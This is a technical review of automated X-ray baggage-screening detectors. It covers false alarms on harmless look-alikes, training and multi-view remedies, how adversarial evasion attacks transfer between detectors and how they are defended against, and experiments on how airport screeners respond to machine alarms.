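| Smiths | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 160 of 200 (80.0%) | 25 of 200 (12.5%) |
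| Smiths | RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 149 of 200 (74.5%) | 37 of 204 (18.1%) |
| Smiths | RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | 160 of 200 (80.0%) | 35 of 170 (20.6%) |
| Nuctech | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 134 of 180 (74.4%) | 20 of 200 (10.0%) |
| Nuctech | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 127 of 200 (63.5%) | 20 of 200 (10.0%) |
| Nuctech | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 120 of 200 (60.0%) | 14 of 200 (7.0%) |
| Nuctech | Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 141 of 200 (70.5%) | 27 of 200 (13.5%) |
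| Nuctech | RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | 86 of 200 (43.0%) | 11 of 200 (5.5%) |
| Nuctech | RetinaNet, ResNet-101 | 81 of 200 (40.5%) | 10 of 200 (5.0%) |

The percentages in eight rows exactly match 200 images of each kind. Those in the other four fit 210, 204 or 170 bracket images and, in one case, 180 images with real items. The paper doesn't mention these differences, so a few detectors may have been tested on slightly different sets of images.

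### The 5% figure

The false-alarm rate of "as low as 5%" in the paper's abstract is for the RetinaNet in the last row, which found only 81 of the 200 real items. The Smiths-trained Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 raised 23 false alarms but found 162 real items. Replacing this Faster R-CNN with the RetinaNet would avoid 13 false alarms on these images but miss another 81 real items.

Precision does not help in choosing between the two detectors. RetinaNet missed more than half of the real items, yet its precision was slightly higher, at 89.0% (81 of 91 flags were correct) compared with 87.6% for Faster R-CNN.

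Gaus and colleagues give only one pair of rates per detector, so we can't tell how many real items Faster R-CNN would still have found at a confidence threshold strict enough to leave only 10 false alarms. They also don't state the confidence threshold they used. Their IoU threshold of 0.7 can't be used to identify false alarms in a bracket image, because the image has no true box to compare detections with.

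The rates are also imprecise. With 200 images, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is about 8% to 17% for Faster R-CNN and about 3% to 9% for the RetinaNet. The intervals for their detection rates are much further apart, at 75% to 86% and 34% to 47%. These intervals assume the images are independent, but the paper doesn't report how many different brackets or bags were used. If a few brackets appear in many images, the true uncertainty is larger.

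For all six networks, the Smiths-trained version found a larger share of the real items than the Nuctech-trained version. This is further evidence against the paper's claim that SIXray gives better detectors in general. But the Smiths-trained detectors may have had an advantage, because Gaus and colleagues prepared the Gilardoni bags in the same way as the Smiths bags and may have reused some of the weapons. The real items may also include firearm parts, for which the Nuctech-trained detectors had no class. The paper lists firearm parts in its evaluation but not in its description of the dataset.

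### Brackets or a new scanner?

The twelve detectors had false-alarm rates between 0% and 0.36% on test images from their own scanners, and between 5% and 21% on the bracket images. Gaus and colleagues say the rates rose because the detectors mistook the brackets for weapons.

However, detection of real items fell too. The Smiths-trained Faster R-CNN with ResNet-101 found 99.87% of the items in the Smiths test images and 81% of those in the Gilardoni images. The rate for the Nuctech-trained RetinaNet with ResNet-101 fell from 83% to 40.5%. The brackets can't have caused this, because they were in other bags. Something else about the Gilardoni images lowered detection, perhaps the colours, the resolution, or the choice of weapons and luggage.

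Whatever it was could also have caused false alarms on shoes, chargers or anything else in the bags. The test has no Gilardoni images of ordinary bags without brackets, so we don't know the false-alarm rate on such images and can't measure the effect of the brackets. If Faster R-CNN flagged 1% of them, the brackets would account for about 21 of its 23 false alarms, but only about 3 if it flagged 10%.

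The size of the fall in detection is also uncertain, because the near-perfect starting point may not include knives. In *On the Use of Deep Learning for the Detection of Firearms*, Gaus, Bhowmik and Breckon report exactly the same rates for all six ResNet-101 detectors, although their data contain only firearms and firearm parts. The Nuctech rates also fit a test set with 630 images of prohibited items. The firearms paper set aside a fifth of its images for testing, which would be 626 of the 3,130 firearm images, but about 1,017 if knife images were included. Knives are harder to detect than firearms, so if many of the 200 real items in the Gilardoni images were knives, some of the fall is due to them and not to the scanner.

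The authors' reading is still plausible. Their examples show all three types of detector drawing a box around a bracket, so the brackets caused at least some of the alarms. They are also right to see some promise in the results. Each detector left at least 79% of the bracket images unflagged and flagged real items at least 3.9 times as often as brackets. A detector that responded to any L-shaped piece of metal would probably have done worse. This evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because some of the real items were knives, and a bracket seen edge-on looks like a plain bar.

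Gaus and colleagues could check their interpretation without any new scans by counting how many of the false boxes overlap a bracket. Scanning each bag again with the bracket removed would be an even better check, because it would give the missing false-alarm rate for the same luggage on the same machine.

Even a perfect version of this test would not measure the false-alarm rate at a checkpoint, which also depends on how many passengers carry such objects. If the detector flagged 11.5% of bags containing a bracket, the brackets would add about 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate if 1 bag in 100 contained one, and more than 1 point if 1 in 10 did.

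*Analysis of the Frequency and Detectability of Objects Resembling Nuclear/Radiological Threats* (2019) measures this kind of frequency in cargo, as the share of shipping containers that hold a dense object at least as large as each of several test objects. About 0.7% of containers seemed to hold a very large one, which turned out to be part of the container's frame. The paper estimates that software that ignored the frame could bring the false-alarm rate below 1% for the larger test objects, but that the rate would stay unacceptably high for the smaller ones because small dense objects are so common. A similar count of metal brackets, tools and bag supports in cabin luggage would make the Durham results much easier to apply.

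### Training on harmless objects

One remedy is to include look-alikes in the training images and label them as background. This is a form of hard-negative training, which concentrates on harmless examples that the detector gets wrong. The focal loss has a similar effect within an image, but it can't help with harmless images that the training software drops. The Durham collection has 3,366 images of harmless bags, according to Akcay and Breckon, but Gaus and colleagues don't mention using them.

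In *Background Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Semi-Supervised Convolutional Object Detection of Threats*, Sigman, Spell and colleagues (2020) trained a detector on two kinds of images. Some were staged, and each of these contained a prohibited item. The others showed ordinary bags from working checkpoints, which contain whatever look-alikes passengers carry. They used two datasets from different scanner vendors. Dataset A had over 6,000 staged images and 35,000 checkpoint images, and Dataset B had over 19,000 staged images and 70,000 checkpoint images.

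The researchers first treated everything in the checkpoint images as background. The resulting detector raised no false alarms on new checkpoint images, which was a bad sign. Every staged image had a prohibited item and no checkpoint image was supposed to, so the network could do well by recognising where an image came from. Possible clues include noise at the edges of the image, quirks of the laboratory machines, and the close spacing of bags at a real checkpoint. A detector that relies on such clues could miss a real firearm at a checkpoint because it has learned that checkpoint images contain no threats.

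To prevent this, Sigman and colleagues used a form of feature alignment. Only the staged images contain weapons, so aligning everything could suppress the features of weapons. The method therefore starts from a rule for two sources with different shares of each class:

p_checkpoint(h) = Σ_c p_staged(h | c) p_checkpoint(c)

Here h stands for the detector's features and c for a class, including background. The rule builds the expected checkpoint features from the staged ones, weighting each class by how common it is at the checkpoint. If every part of a checkpoint image is background, only one term is left:

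p_checkpoint(h) = p_staged(h | background)

The detector should therefore match the checkpoint images only to the backgrounds of the staged images. To do this, Sigman and colleagues used proposed boxes whose IoU with every true item was below 0.01, and they masked out the true items when comparing whole images.

The assumption that checkpoint bags are harmless is quite safe for firearms. According to the paper, the US Transportation Security Administration found 4,432 firearms in carry-on bags in 2019, among about a billion passengers. At that rate, 70,000 bags would contain about 0.3 firearms on average. The assumption is presumably less safe for liquids, since passengers often forget to take a water bottle out of their bag.

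The table compares AP on staged test images for an ordinary Faster R-CNN, trained without the checkpoint images, and for the full method.

| Class | Dataset A, ordinary | Dataset A, with checkpoint bags | Dataset B, ordinary | Dataset B, with checkpoint bags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knives | 0.832 | 0.839 | 0.894 | 0.914 |
| Guns | 0.931 | 0.955 | 0.985 | 0.986 |
| Blunt objects | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.977 | 0.982 |
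| Liquids, aerosols and gels | 0.980 | 0.978 | 0.936 | 0.951 |

Seven of the eight scores rose, by between 0.001 and 0.024. But the method is mainly meant to reduce false alarms on real luggage, and Sigman and colleagues withheld those results for national security reasons. The paper is therefore much better evidence of how training on harmless bags can go wrong than of how well the method fixes the problem.

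Its warning applies to the Durham brackets. If researchers added the 200 bracket images to the Smiths training set, every Gilardoni image in training would show a harmless object, and the network could learn that Gilardoni colours mean "no weapon". It would then pass the look-alike test but miss real firearms on that scanner. To avoid this, they would need to scan brackets and weapons on the same machines and in the same bags. They should also keep some brackets out of training and check that the detection rate for real firearms has not fallen.

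### What material can add

Material information helps only when the look-alike and the prohibited item differ in material. On a Rapiscan scanner, a plastic toy pistol would appear mostly orange and a steel pistol blue, but a steel bracket would also appear blue. Gaus and colleagues describe their brackets as having the same material characteristics as the prohibited items, so colour probably helped little in their test.

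More precise readings might separate a bracket made of aluminium (atomic number 13) from a firearm made mostly of steel (iron has atomic number 26), though the paper doesn't name the metal in the brackets. The closest evidence is the Durham experiment on electrical items, which had mixed results for raw readings and did not include look-alikes. An object's internal structure may be a better cue than its material. A firearm varies in thickness along the barrel and grip while a simple bracket is uniform, and a reading at one energy is enough to show this difference.

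### A second view

An L-shaped bracket can look like a firearm from above and like a flat strip from the side. A scanner with two views could therefore show that many look-alikes are harmless, but the benefit depends on how the system combines the views.

*Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening* uses a Rapiscan scanner with two nearly perpendicular views, and its detector examines each view separately. When the researchers scored each view as a separate image, AP was 0.786 for sharp objects and 0.947 for firearms. When a correct detection in either view counted for both, the scores rose to 0.935 and 0.984. The gain comes entirely from the scoring rule, since the detector was the same. Sharp objects gained the most, probably because a blade seen end-on appears only as a thin line.

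Counting a prohibited item as detected when it is boxed in either view is reasonable, since a screener who sees a box in one view will look at the other. But this rule doesn't remove false alarms, which the researchers added up across both views, so a harmless look-alike has two chances to trigger one.

Suppose, for a rough calculation, that a detector has the Smiths-trained Faster R-CNN's rates in each of two views (81% for real items and 11.5% for brackets) and that its errors in the two views are independent.

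| Rule for an alarm | Real items found | Bracket bags flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One view only | 81% | 11.5% |
| A detection in either view | 96% | 22% |
| A detection in both views | 66% | 1.3% |

The "either" rule nearly doubles the false-alarm rate. The "both" rule nearly eliminates false alarms, but the detector then misses a third of the real items. Errors in real views are unlikely to be independent, because both views show the same object in the same crowded bag, so the true increases and decreases would be smaller.

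A better system would compare the views before deciding. Gaus and colleagues mention earlier work by Mery and others that finds candidate items in single views and then uses the other views to filter out false ones. Two perpendicular views of a bag share one axis, the direction of belt travel, so a real object must occupy the same stretch of the belt in both. *Can a Second-View Image Be a Language?* (2025) criticises existing two-view models because they merge the two images' features without checking for this kind of geometric consistency.

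Recent results measure how well detectors find items, not how well they reject look-alikes. *Dual-view X-ray Detection* (2024) introduces LDXray, a large dataset of paired views from real checkpoints, and reports that a second view raised the score for umbrellas from 33.9% to 58.6%. Umbrellas were one of the harder classes, so the average gain may be much smaller. Umbrellas and brackets both look very different from different angles, but the result does not show how often a second view would clear a bracket that looked like a firearm in the first.

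### Misleading questions in OneFocus

Vision-language models can be tested for false alarms in a different way, by asking about an item that isn't there. *OneFocus* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a category of "misleading" questions in its test of a model for X-ray images. Each question makes a plausible claim about an image, such as that it shows a laptop or a certain number of items, and the model must answer yes or no. Only the wording of the question is misleading, as the researchers did not put look-alike objects in the bags.

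| Model | Misleading questions | Average over six kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| OneFocus | 69.7% | 72.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 68.9% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 54.8% | 56.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 50.2% | 56.7% |
| STING-BEE | 50.0% | 47.8% |

OneFocus leads by 16 points on average but by less than 1 point on misleading questions, where LLaVA-1.5, an older general-purpose model with the lowest average, comes second. Guessing would give about 50%, so three of the five models did little or no better than chance. One of them was *STING-BEE*, whose training conversations could include misleading questions about absent items, with answers that confidently denied that the items were present. Wen and colleagues also report that *STING-BEE* gave unusable answers, such as a single full stop, to 10.9% of the questions on their own dataset, MMXray.

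The researchers suspected that models tend to answer "no" when they don't understand an X-ray image. They tested this by changing the questions so that "no" was always right, and then so that it was always wrong. Qwen2.5-VL scored 70.9% in the first case and 50.1% in the second, which fits their suspicion. OneFocus scored 70.8% and 70.4%, so it has little bias either way, but it still accepted about 29% of the false claims. It scored 69.7% on the original mix of questions. If that set simply combined the two kinds of question, the score would fall between the other two, so the sets must differ in some other way or the scores must vary by about a point between runs.

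The 29% is not comparable with the 5–21% of bracket images that the Durham detectors flagged. Some of the false claims are about the number or parts of an item that is in the bag. The question also suggests what the model should look for, while a detector at a checkpoint gets no such suggestion.

OneFocus gives some support for training on difficult images. Wen and colleagues added the attenuation of prohibited items to that of real bags to make 3,000 synthetic images in which other objects heavily cover the prohibited item. The model scored 69.7% on misleading questions when both stages of training included these images, compared with 58.1% without them. It may have improved because it recognised covered items better and so guessed less. The extra images also meant more training, which could explain part of the gain.

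Two other results are more relevant to look-alikes, but both concern confusion between listed classes rather than checkpoint false alarms caused by harmless objects. In some questions, the model must choose an item's class from several similar ones, such as glass, metal and plastic bottles. OneFocus answered 75.2% of these correctly, and STING-BEE came second with 56.1%. However, a language model chose the wrong options by the meaning of their names, so the items may not look alike on an X-ray image. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that OneFocus makes errors locating items when several in the same bag look similar.

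The Durham brackets do not seem to have a successor. PIDray, EDS, STCray and MMXray are much larger, but their makers organised them around the items a detector should find, and none includes a matched set of harmless objects with the same outlines as those items.

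## Whether one detector's errors carry over to another

Running a second detector on every bag can compensate for the first one's errors only if the two make mistakes on different bags. Shared errors also matter for evasion attacks, because an attacker may have studied a different detector from the one at the checkpoint. Both cases concern the transfer of errors between models, whether those errors are accidental or deliberately caused.

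### Two detectors, 200 images

In the look-alike test, with ResNet-101 and Smiths training images, Faster R-CNN flagged 23 of the 200 harmless bracket images and Mask R-CNN flagged 25. If their errors were independent, both detectors would be expected to flag about 3 of the same images (23 × 25/200 = 2.9). If their errors overlapped fully, Mask R-CNN would flag all 23 of the images that Faster R-CNN flagged.

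The same calculation works for the real items. Faster R-CNN missed 38 of them and Mask R-CNN missed 40. Each figure in the table is out of 200 images.

| Errors | Bracket images flagged by either | Bracket images flagged by both | Real items found by either | Real items found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 45 | 3 | 192 | 130 |
| Fully shared | 25 | 23 | 162 | 160 |

If the detectors' errors are independent, the two rules trade off missed items against false alarms as they did for two views of a bag, but if the detectors share all their errors, adding the second one would make almost no difference under either rule.

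Gaus and colleagues give no results for individual images, and their rates fit both rows equally well. The second row is probably closer to the truth, because the two detectors have nearly the same design, use the same type of network and were trained on the same bags. Some bracket images may also be hard for any detector, in which case even two unrelated detectors would share some errors.

Counting the images that both detectors flagged would help settle whether one detector's errors carry over to the other. If the errors were independent, both detectors would flag seven or more of the same images about 1% of the time.

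### The worst permitted change

An ordinary test uses images as they come from the scanner. An evasion attack instead looks for the change that does the most harm within a set limit. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, write this as a search for the altered image x′ that gives

max L(f(x′), y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is the right answer, f is the model and L is its loss. The limit ε is usually the most that any one pixel may change. Wang and colleagues allow 16 levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

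Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixels, every weight is +1 or −1, and each pixel may change by one level. The worst-case change moves every pixel in the direction that lowers the score, reducing it by 10,000. Random changes mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about √10,000 = 100.

Suppose a second model's weights have the same sign as the first model's at 60% of the pixels. The worst change for the first model then lowers the second model's score by 6,000 − 4,000 = 2,000, which is a fifth of the worst case but 20 times the effect of a random change. Real networks are more complicated than weighted sums, but the example shows that two models can share worst-case errors even when the signs of their weights agree only slightly more often than chance.

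How close an attacker can get to the worst case depends on what they know. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of it. They may be able to send the system inputs and see its outputs, or they may have to build the attack on a different model and rely on it transferring. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case, although black-box attacks are more realistic.

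Even a white-box test can miss the input change that lowers a detector's accuracy the most. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) points out that finding a model's exact accuracy under worst-case changes is generally intractable. The accuracy measured under any particular attack is therefore an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy, and a stronger attack may give a lower figure.

### Why similar models fail together

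Djilani and colleagues review several explanations for transfer. Models trained for the same task may draw similar boundaries between classes, and similar changes to an image may raise their losses. The models may also rely on the same faint patterns, which people don't notice but which correlate with the labels in the training data. These explanations are compatible, and all predict more transfer between models with similar data or features. However, researchers tested most of them on undefended or weakly defended models, often allowing large changes to the image.

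In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) measured how attacks transfer between eleven models for road scenes, including the three types of detector in the Durham tests. They altered 1,000 images to mislead each model in turn, then tested all eleven models on every set. The next table shows the scores of one target, Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone (the part of a detector that extracts features).

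| Model the changes were aimed at | What it has in common with the target | Target's mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | – | 0.302 |
| The target itself | Everything | 0.002 |
| RetinaNet, ResNet-50 | Backbone | 0.003 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | Detector type, similar backbone | 0.057 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | Backbone, most of the detector | 0.088 |
| Faster R-CNN, Swin | Detector type | 0.184 |
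| Mask2Former, Swin | Neither | 0.247 |

Changes aimed at a RetinaNet with the same backbone as the target did almost as much damage to the target as changes aimed at it directly. Changes aimed at a Faster R-CNN with a Swin transformer backbone did much less. Chen and colleagues conclude that the backbone matters more for transfer than the rest of the detector. It is not the only factor, since changes aimed at Mask R-CNN transferred less well than those aimed at RetinaNet, even though Mask R-CNN has more in common with the target.

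Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that classify photographs. When they used one standard method to alter images to mislead ResNet-50, three other convolutional networks misclassified 37–58% of the images and four transformers misclassified 15–28%.

These results suggest that replacing Faster R-CNN with RetinaNet may add little variety if both use the same ResNet. But Chen and colleagues fine-tuned all eleven models on the same collection of road scenes, so the experiment didn't test the effect of different training data. Their table also has no scores for random changes of the same size, so some of the smaller drops, such as from 0.302 to 0.247, could come from noise that would disturb any detector.

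### What a fair test needs

*Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) proposes eight test cases, one for each combination of whether the attacker's model and the target have the same data source, architecture and class balance. For baggage screening, it would be more useful to vary the architecture, the training data and the scanner. Changing one at a time would show which differences reduce transfer, and changing all three at once would give the hardest test.

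A test of transfer should show each detector three versions of the same images: unaltered, randomly changed, and changed to mislead another detector. Suppose a detector misses 10% of items in the unaltered images, 14% after the random changes, and 30% after the changes made to mislead the other detector. Transfer then accounts for 16 percentage points of the 30% miss rate, which is the difference between the last two figures.

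Recent evaluations of models for photographs and faces show what happens without such controls. None used X-ray images, so they are useful for designing a test but not for predicting a baggage detector's score.

Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer on an altered image as a success for the attack. Under one attack method, an adversarially trained model (a defence explained below) gave wrong answers on 39.7% of the images, compared with 7.5% for an undefended transformer. The defended model's rate stayed near 40% under many other methods too, so it would probably have made most of these errors without an attack. When only one particular wrong answer counted as a success, nearly every method had a success rate close to zero against this model. Djilani and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only changes in the model's answer.

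In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) test systems that decide whether a picture of a face is genuine. Ordinary errors are harder to separate from those caused by the attacks in this study. When the attacker's model had a different architecture and the images came from an unfamiliar collection, the attacks had an average success rate of 55.8%. They treat rates of about 50% as evidence of a serious threat, but a detector that guessed between the two possible answers would also be wrong half the time. The detectors were already weaker on the unfamiliar collection before any attack, and the success rate does not subtract those errors.

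The choice of target can also exaggerate transfer. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, with changes of at most 4 levels per pixel, one leading method succeeded on 87.39% of images against an undefended model but on only 2.17% against a model defended by adversarial training. Computing the changes on a defended model instead raised success against defended targets by about 6 percentage points on average and lowered it by 35 points against an undefended one. Transfer therefore seems to increase when the two models are trained similarly, and a test that computes all its changes on undefended models may make a defended target look safer than it is.

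Comparisons between methods are unreliable too. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (2025) re-evaluated 23 attacks against 11 defences and found that unfair settings had led to misleading conclusions. An early attack outperformed all the similar attacks that came after it. Wang and colleagues add that several studies test images with fractional pixel values, which an ordinary image file has to round. They recommend saving the altered images as files before testing them.

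In a 2023 laboratory study, evasion attacks cut the accuracy of several research detectors on X-ray images. The study did not test a scanner maker's own detection software.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts altered images into the training set with their correct labels. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, write it as

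min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

where θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to an image, and E for the average over the training images. The inner part looks for the change that raises the loss most. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image, and the two steps repeat as the network learns. For a detector, L is the usual detection loss.

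The search makes training slower because the program normally has to run the network several times for each weight update. Li and colleagues used a faster version that reuses calculations between updates. They also started from a backbone already adversarially trained on a large collection of photographs. The table shows their results for Faster R-CNN on everyday photographs, as mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The attacker has full knowledge of the detector and tries to make it misclassify objects.

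| Training | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.804 | 0.001 |
| Adversarial, ordinary backbone | 0.585 | 0.190 |
| Adversarial, adversarially pre-trained backbone | 0.697 | 0.322 |

The best version still lost 0.107 on unaltered images, and it scored less than half as high under attack as it did without one. As a rough guide, its gain of 0.321 under attack outweighs that loss only if more than a quarter of the images are attacked. The share at a checkpoint would presumably be far lower, though one successful attack could matter much more than an ordinary miss.

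Accuracy on ordinary images does not always fall so much. Serrano and colleagues found almost no change for their deepfake detectors, perhaps because only a fifth of their training images were altered and the task has two classes. NIST nevertheless describes a trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent.

Serrano and colleagues also show that the protection can be narrow. When the attacker and the detector used the same data but different architectures, the most varied training cut the attack success rate from 68.7% to 6.2%. That training included all three attack methods used in the test, with changes aimed at several models. With a simpler version that included all three methods but no changes aimed at other models, the rate was 20.1%. Leaving the tested method out of the simpler version raised the rate to about 39%.

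When both the dataset and the architecture were different, attacks succeeded between 48.9% and 66.0% of the time after adversarial training, compared with 55.8% before, so the training barely helped in some cases and did harm in others. A new scanner also changes the data, so an airport should not assume that protection learned on its old machine will carry over. It would have to repeat the test on images from the new one.

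Reported results can also overstate how well a defence works. Li and colleagues re-tested a method whose designers had reported an mAP of 0.415 under attack. When Li and colleagues changed only the attack's step size, the defended detector's mAP was 0.007, below the 0.013 for the same detector without any defence.

Certified methods avoid this problem by proving that no change within a given limit can alter the answer. Li and colleagues report that such proofs work only for very small changes when applied to object detectors.

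### Checking the input

Another option is to leave the detector unchanged and look for signs that an image will mislead it. Chen and colleagues do this by comparing the detector's boxes with object outlines drawn by a second model. A box and an outline match if their positions agree well enough and they have the same class. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the share of boxes that match an outline and the share of outlines that match a box.

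Suppose the detector draws 10 boxes, the other model draws 8 outlines, and 6 of them match. The matching shares are 0.60 of the boxes and 0.75 of the outlines, and the score is 0.67. If an attack makes the detector draw 40 boxes, of which only 2 match, the shares drop to 0.05 and 0.25 and the score to 0.08. The system would treat an image as suspicious if its score fell below a chosen threshold.

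The check can work even if an attack misleads both models, as long as they make different errors. The best pairs of models separated altered road scenes from unaltered ones almost perfectly. For every pair, the altered image scored lower than the unaltered one in at least 85% of one-to-one comparisons.

The check would be harder to apply to baggage because most bags contain no prohibited item, while a street usually contains many objects that both models should find. If neither model detects anything, both shares are 0/0 and the score is undefined. The check would need models that also recognise ordinary contents, such as laptops and bottles, and even then it could not reveal an item that both models miss.

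False alerts are another drawback. If 1 in 100 unaltered images fell below the threshold, a lane that screened 5,000 bags a day would produce 50 alerts, nearly all of them about harmless bags. An unfamiliar scanner could add more, because the two models may disagree about images unlike their training data.

Chen and colleagues aimed each set of changes at one model of a pair. An attacker who knew about the check could try to cause the same error in both models, so these results may overstate the protection it gives. NIST recommends testing defences against attackers who know about them, because researchers have often published defences that stronger attacks later broke.

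### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models. It takes more computing than a single model, though two fast detectors could easily keep up with a baggage lane. The larger drawback is that the rule for combining their outputs adds false alarms or missed items.

An ensemble can also inherit a weakness from one of its members. Djilani and colleagues tested an ensemble of a defended model and an ordinary one. It ranked second on a public leaderboard for white-box attacks, but under several transfer attacks it did worse than single models with much simpler defences. They suspect the ordinary member was responsible, because transfer attacks are often developed on models like it.

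Variety among combined detectors should help, but different product names or detector types are poor evidence of variety. Two baggage detectors might share a backbone, pre-training photographs or a collection of staged bags. An airport that wants to combine them could ask both manufacturers to run the same test images and return a result for each image. It could then count their shared misses and false alarms, first on ordinary bags and then on images from each scanner it uses.

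## Studies of screeners and working checkpoints

The number of prohibited items that a detector and a screener find together depends on how the screener responds to correct alarms, false alarms, and images with no alarm, none of which benchmarks measure.

The most useful evidence comes from Swiss experiments with professional screeners and explosives detection systems, which mark areas of an image that could contain explosive material. These systems detect a substance rather than a shape, so the results may not fully apply to detectors for guns and knives. But both kinds of system help the screener in the same way, by drawing a coloured frame around part of the image.

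### Advice or automatic decision

An airport can use these alarms in two ways. In on-screen alarm resolution, the screener examines the marked area and decides whether the alarm is right. In automated decision, every bag with an alarm goes to a second search, where staff open it or test it for traces of explosives.

Hättenschwiler and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared both methods with unaided screening. Automated decision gave the best detection but slightly raised the false-alarm rate, to a level the researchers considered acceptable. Screeners with less than a year's experience benefited substantially from the aid.

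If, for example, the aid marked 75 of 100 explosives and screeners dismissed one correct alarm in five, they would miss 15 explosives that the machine had found. With automated decision, staff would search all 75 marked bags, but screeners could no longer dismiss false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 7%, staff would have to search 70 of every 1,000 harmless bags.

### When most alarms are false

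Screeners who see many false alarms start to ignore correct ones too, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020) measured it with 122 screeners and three simulated aids. When an aid had a false-alarm rate of 20% and 30% of its alarms were correct, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on difficult targets. The researchers recommend giving screeners clear instructions on how to respond to alarms when fewer than half are correct.

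The aids helped little where screeners already did well alone. Where they did worse, an aid with a higher d′ helped a lot. This measure combines the detection rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An aid with H = 75% and F = 7% has d′ = 0.67 − (−1.48) = 2.15. A stricter alarm threshold lowers both rates but, in theory, leaves d′ unchanged, so d′ measures how well the aid separates dangerous bags from harmless ones.

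Accuracy is a poor substitute for d′ when targets are rare. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a later experiment in which the aid was right on 90% of images. An aid that never raised an alarm would have been right on 96%, because only 4% of the images contained targets.

The table compares that experiment with one in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025). The number of correct alarms in the 2022 column is calculated from the published rates.

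| | 2022 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners in the final sample | 98 | 99 |
| Test images per screener | 384 | 534 |
| Images with an explosive | 16 (4%) | 64 (12%) |
| Aid's detection rate | 75% | 75% |
| Aid's false-alarm rate | 9% | 7% |
| Correct alarms | 12 of about 45 (27%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |

The two aids were almost equally good, but the screeners' results were very different. In the 2025 study, screeners found 90–93% of the explosives. Even if they found all 48 that the aid marked, they also found at least 60% of the 16 it missed. In the 2022 study, the aid improved detection on the easier images, but on the harder ones, screeners ignored many alarms and missed many explosives. They also missed most of the explosives that the aid did not mark.

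The lower share of correct alarms in 2022 and the harder images may both have contributed, but the experiments can't separate their effects. The researchers say screeners missed unmarked explosives because they relied too much on the aid. That is plausible, but no group worked on the harder images without an aid, so some of those explosives may have been too hard to see.

### Alarms in the wrong place

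The 2025 experiment mainly studied what happens when an explosives alarm marks a harmless area of an image that also contains a gun or knife. Screeners had 15 seconds per image to click on a suspected item or clear the bag. Each screener received 48 correct alarms and 32 wrong ones. One group saw all the wrong alarms on images without a prohibited item, another saw them all on images with a gun or knife, and the third saw 16 on each kind.

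Screeners whose false alarms were all on harmless images found the most knives. The gap between groups was about 8 percentage points. The difference was smaller and less consistent for guns, which are easier to recognise.

The effect on images with a misplaced alarm may be larger than the overall loss of 8 points. In the group with only misplaced alarms, 16 of the 32 knife images had one. If the alarms had no effect on the other 16, the loss on the marked images would be about 16 points. However, the mixed group had misplaced alarms on only 8 knife images and did no better. Either the alarms also affected how screeners searched other images, or some of the gap came from differences between the people in each group, which had only about 33 members.

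Screeners accepted the aid's correct alarms far more often than its wrong ones, and their own false-alarm rate did not exceed the aid's. Huegli and colleagues still recommend a second search for every bag with an explosives alarm, while the screener continues to check the image for other items.

The experiment had no unaided group, so it does not show whether screeners did better with the aid than without it. It also tested errors by an explosives aid, not by a gun or knife detector. Screeners can probably tell at a glance whether a box contains a gun, which should weaken the cry-wolf effect. Knives may be different because they are harder to recognise.

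CASRA (2025) ran an eye-tracking experiment on this kind of system to find out how much correct gun and knife alarms improve detection, whether a missed threat has a negative effect, and whether screeners focus less when they have the aid. CASRA announced the experiment in June 2025, before analysing the data.

### 100,000 bags

Prohibited items were far more common in the laboratory experiments than they are in real luggage. The table shows how their rarity affects alarms at a checkpoint, using a hypothetical 100,000 bags, of which 10 contain firearms and 2,000 contain harmless look-alikes. It applies the rates of two detectors from the Durham look-alike test and excludes false alarms on other bags.

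| Detector | Detection / false-alarm rate | Firearms found | Firearms missed | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 81% / 11.5% | 8 | 2 | 230 | 3.4% |
| RetinaNet | 40.5% / 5% | 4 | 6 | 100 | 3.9% |

Choosing Faster R-CNN leads to about four more firearms detected and 130 more false alarms per 100,000 bags. If each search takes three minutes, the false alarms add 6.5 hours of work, which seems reasonable for the additional detections.

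Faster R-CNN might do better still with a stricter threshold. Its d′ is 2.08, compared with 1.40 for RetinaNet. If the normal curves assumed by d′ fit these detectors, Faster R-CNN would still find about 67% of the firearms at a 5% false-alarm rate. It would then find between six and seven firearms with the same 100 false alarms as RetinaNet.

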